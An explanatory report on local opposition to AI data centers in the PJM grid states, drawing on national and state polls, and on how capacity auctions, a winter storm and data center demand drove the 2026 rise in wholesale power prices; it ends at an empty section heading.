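# Public opposition to local data centers and rising electricity prices in the PJM states

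## What is PJM, and who decides where a data center is built?

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data. Companies have run them for decades, but artificial intelligence (AI) has made them larger and more numerous, and in much of the United States residents now organize to keep them out. Electricity has also become more expensive over the same period, and many people blame data centers. Both complaints arise in the territory of PJM Interconnection, the company that runs the power grid and the wholesale power market for about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. Gizmodo's *Power Prices in Eastern U.S. Spike 76% Thanks to AI Data Centers* cited two findings from the same week of May 2026. The polling firm Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose the construction of data centers in their area. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor,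 reported that wholesale power in PJM cost an average of $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier.

To judge whether opposition to data centers is a reaction to rising electricity prices, it helps to know who decides what. Local officials can refuse a data center but have no say over the regional price of power. Other bodies oversee that price, and they have no power to block a data center.

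### How large is a data center?

Developers and utilities measure a data center by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). A megawatt is a rate of electricity use. A data center that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour, the unit in which wholesale markets price electricity.

Traditional data centers use between 10 and 25 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), while the biggest AI centers can exceed 100 MW. Training an AI model means running one enormous calculation across thousands of chips that draw a lot of power and constantly exchange results, so it is more efficient to put them on one site. Serving the finished model to millions of users takes many more chips. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before,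 and that use by AI-focused centers grew even faster. Total electricity demand grew by 3%.

News stories often translate megawatts into homes. The average US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to *Energy use in homes* from the EIA, the federal government's energy statistics agency. That is an average of 1.2 kilowatts over the year's 8,760 hours. A 100 MW data center therefore uses as much electricity as about 83,000 homes, and a 1 GW campus as much as about 830,000. The IEA equates 100 MW with 100,000 households, or one kilowatt each, and says the largest data center under construction would use as much as 2 million households.

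The calculation assumes that the data center draws its full rated power in every hour of the year. Most draw less, and new ones may draw much less. The companies that own PJM's transmission lines have told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve PJM's market rules, that many data centers open well below their eventual demand and then grow into it (*Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026). The number of homes also varies by state. Using the 2022 state averages in EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?*, the same 100 MW equals about 59,000 homes in Louisiana or 142,000 in Hawaii. A home's demand on a hot afternoon can be several times its annual average, so at that hour 100 MW covers far fewer homes than the usual comparison implies.

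### What PJM does

For most of the 20th century, each utility built its own power plants to serve its own customers. *Low-Energy Fridays*, a newsletter from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, explains that this left each utility with spare plants that sat idle most of the time, and that customers could get stuck with high prices while cheaper power existed elsewhere. About 30 years ago, FERC wrote rules for regional organizations that would run a shared market across several states. PJM is one of these organizations. Its initials come from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, the three states in its former name.

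According to PJM's *Who We Are*, its territory now covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states: New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Virginia, West Virginia, Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee, North Carolina, Indiana, Michigan and Illinois. In a fact sheet, PJM (2024) reported an area of 368,906 square miles, 88,185 miles of high-voltage line and about 180,000 MW of generating capacity. PJM directs the lines and plants but owns none of them, and it compares its role to that of air traffic controllers.

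PJM's boundary splits some states. In Illinois, Commonwealth Edison, which serves the Chicago area, is in PJM, while Ameren, which serves customers further south, is in a neighboring grid.

The densest cluster of data centers in PJM is in Northern Virginia, in and around Loudoun County. Two trade groups that promote newer power-line technology called the area "data center alley" in comments to FERC, and cited an expectation that PJM will host as much as 70% of future US data center development. That is an upper figure, and the groups have a reason to stress the need for new lines, but other comments in the same FERC order also describe very fast growth. AES Ohio, the utility around Dayton, forecasts 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak. Buckeye Power, which supplies rural cooperatives in Ohio, complained about costs that cross state lines. It said that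 roughly 10 GW of growth in the Virginia-centered zone of the utility Dominion, most of it from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

### Wholesale price and retail bill

Households do not buy power from PJM. Their utility or another supplier does, and what it pays is the wholesale price, in dollars per megawatt-hour. That price has three main parts:

- Energy is the electricity itself, which the market buys almost minute by minute to match demand.
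- Capacity is a promise by a power plant or other resource to be available when the grid needs it, which PJM buys separately in an auction held well in advance.
- Transmission is the cost of the high-voltage lines that carry power from the plants to local networks.

Sherman (2026), writing for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, divides a household's retail electricity bill into supply, the cost of the electricity, and delivery, the cost of getting it to the home. Taxes and fees are added to these. Some utilities count transmission as supply and others count it as delivery. Neighborhood poles and wires, and the crews that repair them, cost money whatever happens in PJM's market, so a 76% rise in the wholesale price does not raise the bill by 76%.

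### Who controls what

Towns and counties control land use mainly through zoning, the local code and map that determine what an owner may build on each piece of land. According to AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from a construction industry association, reviewers usually begin by checking whether the existing zoning permits the project. If it does, the developer may need only technical approvals from local staff, and the elected board may never vote on whether a data center belongs there. Otherwise, the developer must ask for a rezoning, which changes what the owner may build, or a special permit, which allows one particular use under conditions. Local governments can also rewrite the code before anyone applies. AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use* recommends this to communities that want to limit data centers. A moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or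 approving applications, gives them time to do it.

State utility commissions control what retail customers pay. They approve the rates and tariffs (the published terms on which a utility serves each class of customer) of the utilities they regulate. Michigan's commission, for example, has approved a special tariff for data centers of 100 MW or more. *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*, from the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, points out that state commissions also decide how to divide wholesale costs among retail customers.

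A utility commission does not normally choose a data center's site. Regulators in North Dakota, which is outside PJM, said in Minot Daily News' *What PSC regulates in data center boom* (2026) that they can make a data center pay for the substation it needs but cannot decide where it is built. In some states, however, an energy commission decides where large consumers may connect to the grid, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026), and that gives it an indirect say over location. State environmental agencies may also have to issue permits, especially when a project includes its own power plant.

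FERC regulates wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states, and PJM runs its market under rules that FERC has approved. In its June 2026 order, FERC set out how it thinks these powers apply to large loads, which it proposed to define as new commercial or industrial customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site. It claimed exclusive authority over how grid companies study whether their lines can serve such a customer. It left the states in charge of the terms of retail sales, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the project itself.

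On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large electricity customers to the grid. PJM had wanted the power to cut back supply to large customers that had no matching new generation. FERC objected that this intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

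A county board, then, can control what is built on a site but not the regional power price. Sherman tells Illinois residents who have been crowding public meetings that blocking a nearby data center will not by itself shield them from higher bills, because customers across a utility's whole territory share its delivery costs and the capacity auctions cover many states. If the developer moves the project to another county in PJM, total demand in PJM stays the same. If the developer cancels a project of, say, 100 MW, the grid avoids demand equal to less than 0.1% of its generating capacity. Refusals by hundreds of counties could have a larger effect, but no single board controls that.

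State legislatures can take away even local governments' power over land. The Regulatory Review notes that West Virginia has prohibited its counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way". State officials can also restrict data centers, as in New York, outside PJM, where the governor imposed a temporary statewide moratorium on new construction.

### From site search to construction

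Projects differ, and some steps overlap or change places, but a typical one that needs a vote on its land goes roughly as follows.

| Stage | What happens | What residents know | Can they still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site search | The developer, often through an intermediary, compares sites in confidence | Usually nothing | Only through limits already in the local code |
| Land option | The developer pays an owner for the right to buy the land later | Usually nothing, perhaps a rumor | As above |
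| Utility request | The developer asks the local utility for power, and the utility studies which new lines it would need | Rarely anything | As above |
| Public announcement | The company, local officials or a reporter makes the project public | Most learn of it here | Yes, by pressing officials to refuse it or adopt a moratorium |
| Hearing | Local officials take comments on the application | The main details | Yes |
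| Vote | The board grants or refuses the rezoning or special permit | The outcome | Yes, and this is the last clear chance |
| Permits | Agencies issue building and environmental permits | Whatever is on the public record | With difficulty, mostly in court |
| Construction | Crews build, often in phases | What they can see and hear | Rarely |

A project gains much of its momentum during the steps in the first three rows. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian 2026), a study of 2,191 projects, describes how developers negotiate over land, infrastructure and tax incentives before the public hears of a plan. Money spent at that point gives the company a reason to defend the site, and officials who have backed the project have a reason to move quickly. Waterloo, Iowa, had promised a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar before residents found out. Residents then pressed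 for a pause on data centers, and the council adopted one.

When a developer's request leads a utility to expect a large new customer, the utility can ask PJM to raise its load forecast, the estimate of future demand that PJM uses to set how much capacity the auction must buy. A proposed data center can therefore add to the regional price before the people who would live beside it know about the proposal.

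How early residents find out about a project depends partly on the local press. Miklian looked at 191 counties where a first data center project appeared between January 2025 and August 2026. By the month the project entered his records, journalists had reported on it in 60% of the counties with at least three local news outlets and in 40% of those with fewer. This is a correlation, and counties with more outlets probably differ in other ways, such as size. Even in the 15 counties where reporters gave the date of a coming hearing, vote or meeting, the median notice was only 12 days. Residents turned up or spoke in 11 of those counties.

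The vote matters so much because a permit generally gives the developer rights under the rules in force on the date it is issued, so a later change in the code may not affect the project. Councils sometimes protect pending applications as well. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, which is outside PJM, adopted a 180-day pause on new applications for data centers of 20 MW or more, but it let two projects already in permitting continue under the old rules. Opponents who come forward that late can still sue, and some have, arguing that their local government skipped required steps in the permitting process.

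## What did the 71% poll measure, and do other polls agree?

Gallup released its results on May 13, 2026, the same week as the market monitor's report on wholesale prices. It had interviewed respondents between March 2 and 18, so they could not have been reacting to that report, though some had probably noticed their own bills going up.

In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), Gallup asked people whether they favored or opposed, strongly or somewhat, the construction of a data center in their area to support AI technology in the United States. The 71% combines the 48% who were strongly opposed and the 23% who were somewhat opposed. Another 20% were somewhat in favor and 7% strongly in favor, leaving about 2% with no opinion. The question was part of the Gallup Poll Social Series, whose surveys normally interview about 1,000 adults. A sample of that size has a margin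 of error of about 4 percentage points, too small to put the majority in doubt.

Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed. The parties differed more in how strongly they felt, with 56% of Democrats strongly opposed, compared with 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans. Women (55%) were more likely than men (43%) to be strongly opposed. Total opposition was 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. Jones found no meaningful differences by age, race, education or income, or between cities and the countryside.

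Gallup modeled the wording of its data center question on one it has asked since 2001 about building a nuclear power plant nearby. In the same March survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, 18 points below the 71% who opposed a data center. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never gone above 63%. The 53% figure may be the most informative number in the release, because people oppose many kinds of construction near their homes and 71% is hard to interpret by itself.

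### Why other polls give lower numbers

A University of Pennsylvania survey found much less opposition than Gallup did at about the same time. In February and March, 49% of US adults opposed new data centers in their area, compared with Gallup's 71%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Annenberg's next survey, of 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19, found 61% opposed, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

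The gap is probably mainly because Annenberg lets people say they neither support nor oppose a data center. In the summer survey, 25% chose that answer. Gallup offered only degrees of favor and opposition, and nearly everyone picked one. Among people who took a side, the results are almost the same, with 70% opposed in Annenberg's spring survey (49% of all respondents were opposed and 21% in favor) and 72% in Gallup's.

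Gallup's question also mentions AI, while Annenberg's asks only about new data centers. An experiment by the polling firm Change Research suggests that this difference matters little, even though many people dislike AI. In April 2026 the firm surveyed 2,702 registered voters using two versions of its questions. One described data centers as powering technologies such as AI, and the other said only that they store and process information. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that opposition to building them anywhere in the country was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it. Opposition to a data center in the voter's own area was about 65% with either wording.

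The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 adults, also suggests that the answer choices affect the result. Its question was nearly the same as Gallup's, including the mention of AI, but it added "no opinion" as a possible answer. The survey found 65% opposed and fewer than one in five in favor. It took place in June, when other surveys showed opposition rising, so Gallup's exact question might well have produced a figure above 71%.

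The information people read just before the question may affect their answers more than whether the question names AI. In November 2025 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, who converted the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, almost exactly neutral, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). A month later YouGov surveyed 2,247 registered voters for researchers at the California Institute of Technology, and more than 60% opposed a local data center. These voters had first read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a single month.

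*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey 2026) describes an experiment within that survey. One random third of the voters also learned how many swimming pools or golf courses the water would supply, and another third learned how many homes the electricity would power. The comparisons hardly changed the answers. But every group saw the raw figures, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered without them. Change Research polled voters in the same two weeks and found 52% opposed to local data centers, which suggests that the figures increased opposition.

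A June 2026 poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners found that 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose it, Axios reported. Other pollsters were finding majority opposition at the time, so this result is best treated as an outlier. Even so, 49% of Milltown's respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 16% opposed one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Some respondents who would support a data center near their home therefore did not oppose a moratorium.

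### How quickly opinion changed

Pollsters' methods differ so much that following one pollster over time is safer than combining figures from several. Change Research has the most useful series because it asked about data centers at three distances and started in March 2025, when most voters said they had heard little or nothing about data centers in their communities.

| Where the data center would be | March 2025: support / oppose | December 2025: support / oppose | April 2026: support / oppose |
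|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
| The voter's local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| Property near the voter's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

In 13 months, public opinion on local data centers went from two-to-one support to more than two-to-one opposition. Opposition to data centers anywhere in the country grew just as much, by 39 points, so people weren't only objecting to having them nearby.

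Politico's series begins later and at a much lower level. In January 2026, 28% of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, and by October 50% did, according to Politico's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). In December 2025, Change Research had found 64% opposed to one near their home. The difference must come largely from how the two firms ask and whom they reach, because opinion cannot have swung back and forth that far. Both firms' polls still show a steep rise in opposition.

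Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between Annenberg's spring and summer 2026 surveys, the largest shift on any of their questions about AI. Views of AI itself barely changed. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next 10 years was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. These results help rule out a general turn against AI as the explanation for the increase, although dislike of AI may still be part of why so many people were opposed in the first place.

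Heavy AI users are also about as likely as other people to oppose a data center nearby. In the summer survey, 60% of heavy users, 60% of light users and 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month opposed one. The groups differed much more on AI's effect on the country, which 54% of nonusers and 29% of heavy users expected to be negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also reports that people's initial level of AI use did not predict whether they later opposed data centers.

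In their December 2025 survey, Clark and Halsey found that moderate and heavy AI users were about 20 points more supportive of local data centers than other voters, and that younger voters were more supportive than older ones. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30, at 70%, and the least among those 65 and older, at 57%. Young people and AI users may have turned against data centers faster than everyone else in those months, but the two surveys also differed in wording and in whom they sampled, so it is hard to be sure.

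### Virginia and New Jersey

Virginia has had large data centers longer than any other state in PJM. In 2023, 69% of voters there told the Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School that they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community. In a second poll, conducted March 26 to 31, 2026, only 35% said so. Halper, Clement and colleagues report in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them* that the fall was steepest among Democrats, from 72% to 28%. Dismay about data centers had also reached parts of the state far from the cluster in Northern Virginia.

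The sample was 1,101 registered voters, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. The 35% were comfortable with data centers, which is not quite the same as favoring them, so the figure can't be compared directly with Gallup's 27% in favor. The two Virginia polls used the same question, so their results can be compared. They also go back further than most of the national series, and show that residents can welcome data centers and then change their minds after many are built.

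The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,004 New Jersey adults, conducted September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. In the survey, 72% opposed a data center in their own town or city, including 54% who were strongly opposed, and 21% were in favor. Opposition was 64% for a data center in a neighboring county and 62% for one anywhere in the state. Support for a data center where respondents live was highest among Republicans, at 34%, compared with 19% among independents and 14% among Democrats.

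In October, Stockton University also asked New Jersey voters about three locations. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that they split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Distance made much more difference here than in the Rutgers survey. Electricity prices alone would not explain why opposition rose with proximity in either survey, since a data center in the next county adds as much to PJM demand as one down the road. People seem to have other concerns as well about data centers in their own town. But the 62% in the Rutgers survey who did not want one anywhere in the state cannot all be objecting to local effects such as the view.

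Earlier polls in the state were about stopping construction, which is a different question. In the spring, 56% of the 642 voters surveyed for Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers* said they would support a ban in their own town, and 22% were against one. In an April poll by Fairleigh Dickinson University, 65% of voters favored a temporary moratorium and 32% opposed it (Friedman, 2026, *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*). That moratorium would have lasted until New Jersey built more power plants, so the question gave voters both a reason for the pause and a condition for ending it. The 65% should therefore not count as support for a halt regardless of its terms. The International Union of Operating Engineers, whose members work on large construction projects and could expect jobs from new plants, sponsored the poll.

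### The newest national polls

By autumn 2026, almost every national poll found more people against a local data center than for one, but the margin varied widely. In September, a survey by the consultancy Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, found 46% opposed and 26% in favor. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that data centers had the least support of the 10 kinds of project listed, which included power plants, office complexes and shopping malls. In Ansolabehere's November 2025 survey, data centers had done better than petrochemical facilities.

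CNBC's October poll found 63% opposed to a nearby AI data center and 13% in favor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a breakdown by party in which 80% of Democrats were opposed and 4% in favor, while 24% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters were in favor. Even among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, most of whom want companies to keep developing advanced AI, 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29% supported one.

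The highest figures come from voters in the November 3 midterm elections. Lundry reports that 76% of voters in both the NBC and CBS exit polls opposed a data center in their community, as did about three-quarters in the AP Voter Poll. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that big majorities were opposed in every state it treated as a Senate battleground.

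Two weeks after the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported much lower opposition. Its survey of 1,045 likely voters between November 15 and 17 found 57% opposed and 35% in favor. Opposition is very unlikely to have dropped 19 points in two weeks, and Rasmussen's own figure had risen from 52% in July. The difference probably comes partly from whom each pollster reached. Democrats and Republicans were 25 points apart in the CBS poll, so a sample with more Republicans will show less opposition.

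The table applies the calculation used above for Gallup and Annenberg to the 2026 national polls that give figures for both sides. The last column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Oppose | Support | Opponents among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup, in Jones | March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
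| Change Research, local area | April | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners, in Axios | June | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First, in Route Fifty | September | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| CNBC, in Political Wire | October | 63% | 13% | 83% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November | 57% | 35% | 62% |

The three spring polls agree closely when neutral answers are excluded. The later polls still differ, so the answer choices can't fully explain the differences between polls. Even so, opponents lead by a wide margin in every poll in the table except Milltown's, and Gallup's 71% seems to fairly describe people who had to choose a side in the spring of 2026. It doesn't mean that 71% of Americans have a settled objection, because about a quarter of Americans will say they have no preference if a pollster offers that option.

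### A general question and a particular project

Respondents in these polls had to imagine the data center. Gallup did not tell them how large it would be, how far away, how noisy, where its power and water would come from or what it would pay in taxes. They could take "your area" to mean the next field or the next county. A resident at a zoning hearing knows at least some of these details, and could be more or less hostile there than in a poll.

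Many people also answer these polls with limited knowledge of data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that most Americans said in June they did not know a lot about data centers, but that people tended not to favor a local one regardless of how much they felt they knew. In the Milltown poll, only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home.

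University of Virginia researchers asked the 2,642 people in their survey who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate, paid to all local residents, would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, while 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million. These amounts are rough at best, because people are not very good at predicting how they would respond to a hypothetical offer. But the answers suggest that opposition to an unspecified data center depends partly on the terms, and that a sizable minority would refuse almost any offer.

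Opposing a data center in a survey doesn't necessarily mean acting on that opposition. *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*, by the polling firm Verasight, found that 40.1% of respondents would consider signing a petition against a proposal in their community, 25.5% would consider speaking against it at a local meeting, and 37.5% would take no action. Fewer people would probably follow through, since telling a pollster is easier than spending an evening at a county board meeting. But a few dozen determined people can fill a hearing room, whatever the rest of the county thinks.

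The national polls are even less useful for telling whether people in PJM differ from other Americans. Gallup's regions don't match PJM's territory. It groups New Jersey and Pennsylvania with New England in the East, Ohio and Illinois with Minnesota in the Midwest, and Virginia with Texas in the South. With about 1,000 interviews nationwide, each region has at most a few hundred respondents, and chance could account for much of the 8-point difference between the East and the Midwest.

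New Jersey's 72% is close to Gallup's national figure, but it comes from a different pollster six months later. Clark and Halsey found in 2025 that opposition was much the same in California, New York, Texas and Florida, none of which is in PJM. A proper comparison would require asking large samples inside and outside PJM the same question at the same time. That would help show whether rising power prices are the main cause of the opposition, because if they are, it should be stronger where prices have risen most.

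## Why did PJM power prices rise, and how much was due to data centers?

PJM's wholesale price rose 76% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, from $77.78 to $136.53 per megawatt-hour. Most of the rise came from energy, which a winter storm had made very expensive. Data centers explain roughly a fifth of it, counting only their effect on the price of capacity. Some news reports attributed the whole rise to data centers, which the market monitor's figures don't support. Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), for example, attributed it to "rampant demand from data centers". Data centers have had a much larger effect on the capacity auctions themselves, and customers will be paying for the auctions already held until May 2029.

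### What the 76% consisted of

The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, split the $58.75 increase into its parts in the press release *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). The last column of the table shows each part's share, calculated from those amounts.

| Part of the wholesale price, per MWh | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Increase | Share of the increase |
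|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $54.67 | $97.56 | $42.90 (78.5%) | 73% |
| Capacity | $3.57 | $17.78 | $14.21 (398%) | 24% |
| Transmission | $17.86 | $18.80 | $0.94 (5.3%) | 2% |
| Reserves, administration and other services | $1.68 | $2.39 | $0.71 (42%) | 1% |

Much of the energy increase came in January, when Winter Storm Fern hit the region late in the month. The wholesale price averaged $192.63 per megawatt-hour in January, $120.17 in February and $84.85 in March, according to Monitoring Analytics' April *Market Monitor Report* (2026). By March, the energy portion was less than a dollar higher than a year earlier. The total wholesale price was still $19 higher, and capacity accounted for $17 of that increase.

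The monitor attributed 42% of the increase in the real-time energy price to fuel and other consumables. Natural gas is the largest part of the energy price in PJM, and plants that burn oil, an expensive fuel, produced 43% more electricity than in the first quarter of 2025. The monitor attributed another 10% of the increase to markups and other signs of sellers' market power.

Another 27.5% came from what PJM calls transmission constraint penalty factors. Sometimes a power line reaches its limit and no change in the output of nearby plants can relieve it. PJM's operators may then let the flow exceed the limit, and the market software factors a preset penalty, normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour, into the local price. Monitoring Analytics objected in its August *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that PJM often triggers the penalty by lowering a line's limit in the software, typically by 5%. The monitor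 considers about 94% of the penalties triggered this way to be mistakes. If that is right, customers paid congestion charges for some power flows that the lines could have handled.

Data centers probably also contributed to the energy increase. Average demand grew by 3.1% between the two quarters, and PJM has to run more expensive plants to meet higher demand. Lines in Northern Virginia's "data center alley" exceeded their limits for several hours on May 26. But the violations on the 500-kilovolt lines, which affect prices over a wide area, happened mainly during the storm. As Utility Dive (2026) pointed out, the monitor has estimated only how much data centers add to capacity costs, not to energy or transmission costs.

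The 398% increase in capacity costs is so large because a new auction price took effect between the two quarters. Each capacity price applies from June through the following May. Capacity added $4.16 to the price of a megawatt-hour in May 2025 and $18.12 in June. From then until the end of the year, capacity cost more than transmission every month, for the first time since 2019 (Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026)). Since June 2026, year-over-year comparisons have been between two periods with high capacity prices. In July 2026, capacity cost only 11% more than in July 2025.

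The overall increase has shrunk accordingly. Based on the monitor's monthly figures, power cost about $92 per megawatt-hour in the second quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier. The average for January through July was $116.53, up 46.5% from $79.57 in the same months of 2025. The price was high in July, at $124.30, mostly because energy prices had climbed again.

The monitor calculated that the average for those seven months would have been $106.05 if data centers had not raised the price of capacity. The difference, $10.48, is 9% of the wholesale cost of power. The monitor also attributes to data centers 63% of the charges from the auction in force in the first quarter. Applying that share to the quarter's capacity cost gives about $11 per megawatt-hour, or 19% of the $58.75 increase. In the first half of 2026, data centers raised capacity costs by about $4.5 billion, while the penalties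 on congested lines cost $3.9 billion more than in the first half of 2025.

### How the capacity auction sets a price

The monitor can trace the influence of data centers most clearly in the capacity part of the price, because PJM uses a forecast that lists data centers to decide how much capacity to buy. PJM normally holds each capacity auction more than three years before the delivery year begins, but after a series of delays it held the latest one, in July 2026, only about 23 months ahead. The figures below come from PJM's report on that auction, the *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

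1. PJM forecasts the highest demand of the delivery year. For 2028/29 this was about 166,000 MW.
2. It adds a reserve for plant failures and extreme weather. The target was 20% more installed capacity than peak demand, which PJM calculates would limit power shortages to one day in 10 years on average.
3. It discounts each plant's rated capacity to reflect how much of it is likely to be available when supply is tightest. The type of plant that PJM uses as its benchmark counts for 79% of its rating. PJM states its requirement in these discounted megawatts too, which is why the requirement, 156,013 MW, was lower than the forecast peak.
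4. Owners of plants offer their capacity and name the lowest price they would accept. Most existing plants must take part, and PJM limits what they can ask for. Large customers can also offer to cut their use in an emergency, which the industry calls demand response.
5. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until supply meets a demand curve, a schedule of how much it will pay at each level of reserves. The price at that point goes to every accepted seller, whatever it asked for.

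An old nuclear plant that would have run anyway therefore earns as much per discounted megawatt as a new gas plant. The market is designed this way so that high prices encourage companies to build and low prices discourage them.

A small shortage is very expensive in PJM's capacity auction. Few companies can build a power plant in two years, so a higher price brings in little extra supply, and a price set two years earlier doesn't lead households to use less power on a hot afternoon. A few thousand megawatts of extra demand can therefore raise the price by hundreds of dollars per megawatt-day, and customers pay the new price on all the capacity PJM buys. Between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2026/27, the price rose from $28.92 to $329.17 per megawatt-day. Applied to 134,205 MW for 365 days, that $300.25 increase adds $14.7 billion a year.

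| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | PJM's simulated price without the collar | Capacity bought in the auction (MW) | Reserve target | Reserve obtained | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No collar | 147,479 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No collar | 135,684 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 134,205 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $16.1 billion |
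| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 134,478 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 138,318 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $16.4 billion |

The prices apply to most of the region. In the first two auctions, some areas with limited transmission paid more, so the charges are higher than these prices alone would suggest.

The capacity price rose ninefold in the auction for 2025/26, even though PJM still obtained more capacity than its target. Its margin above the target shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 0.7. PJM first fell short of the target two auctions later, when a price collar was already holding the price down.

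### The price collar and the July 2026 auction

The $269.92 result alarmed state governments. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC that the next auction could cost customers far more, and threatened to take his state out of PJM. He and PJM settled on a temporary collar for 2026/27 and 2027/28, with a minimum price of about $175 per megawatt-day and a maximum of about $325, which PJM later extended. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*, credits Shapiro's threat, along with pressure from other governors and the White House, for a cap that now lasts through 2029. The exact maximum varies slightly each year because PJM has to convert it into discounted megawatts. All three auctions with a collar have ended at the maximum.

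In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought $16.4 billion of capacity but was still 6,831 MW, or 4.4%, short of its requirement, even after counting utilities that supply their own capacity. PJM describes this as running the system with "slimmer reserves and greater level of risk", though blackouts in 2028 are not certain. It was the second large shortfall in a row, and under PJM's rules a third would require a special backstop auction to secure more supply.

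PJM also simulated the auction without the collar, using sellers' actual offers. The simulated price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in Commonwealth Edison's territory around Chicago. Charges would have been $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than with the collar, but PJM would have obtained only 77 MW of additional capacity. The simulation accepted every year-round offer, so almost no more capacity was available at any price.

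The cap therefore did not cause the shortage in that auction, but it could make later shortages worse. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment, and admits that it doesn't know what companies would have offered if they had expected higher prices. Three auctions at the cap have brought little construction, which may or may not be because of the cap. In the latest, new plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 MW. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the result showed that the current system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity", and warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

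### How the monitor puts a cost on data centers

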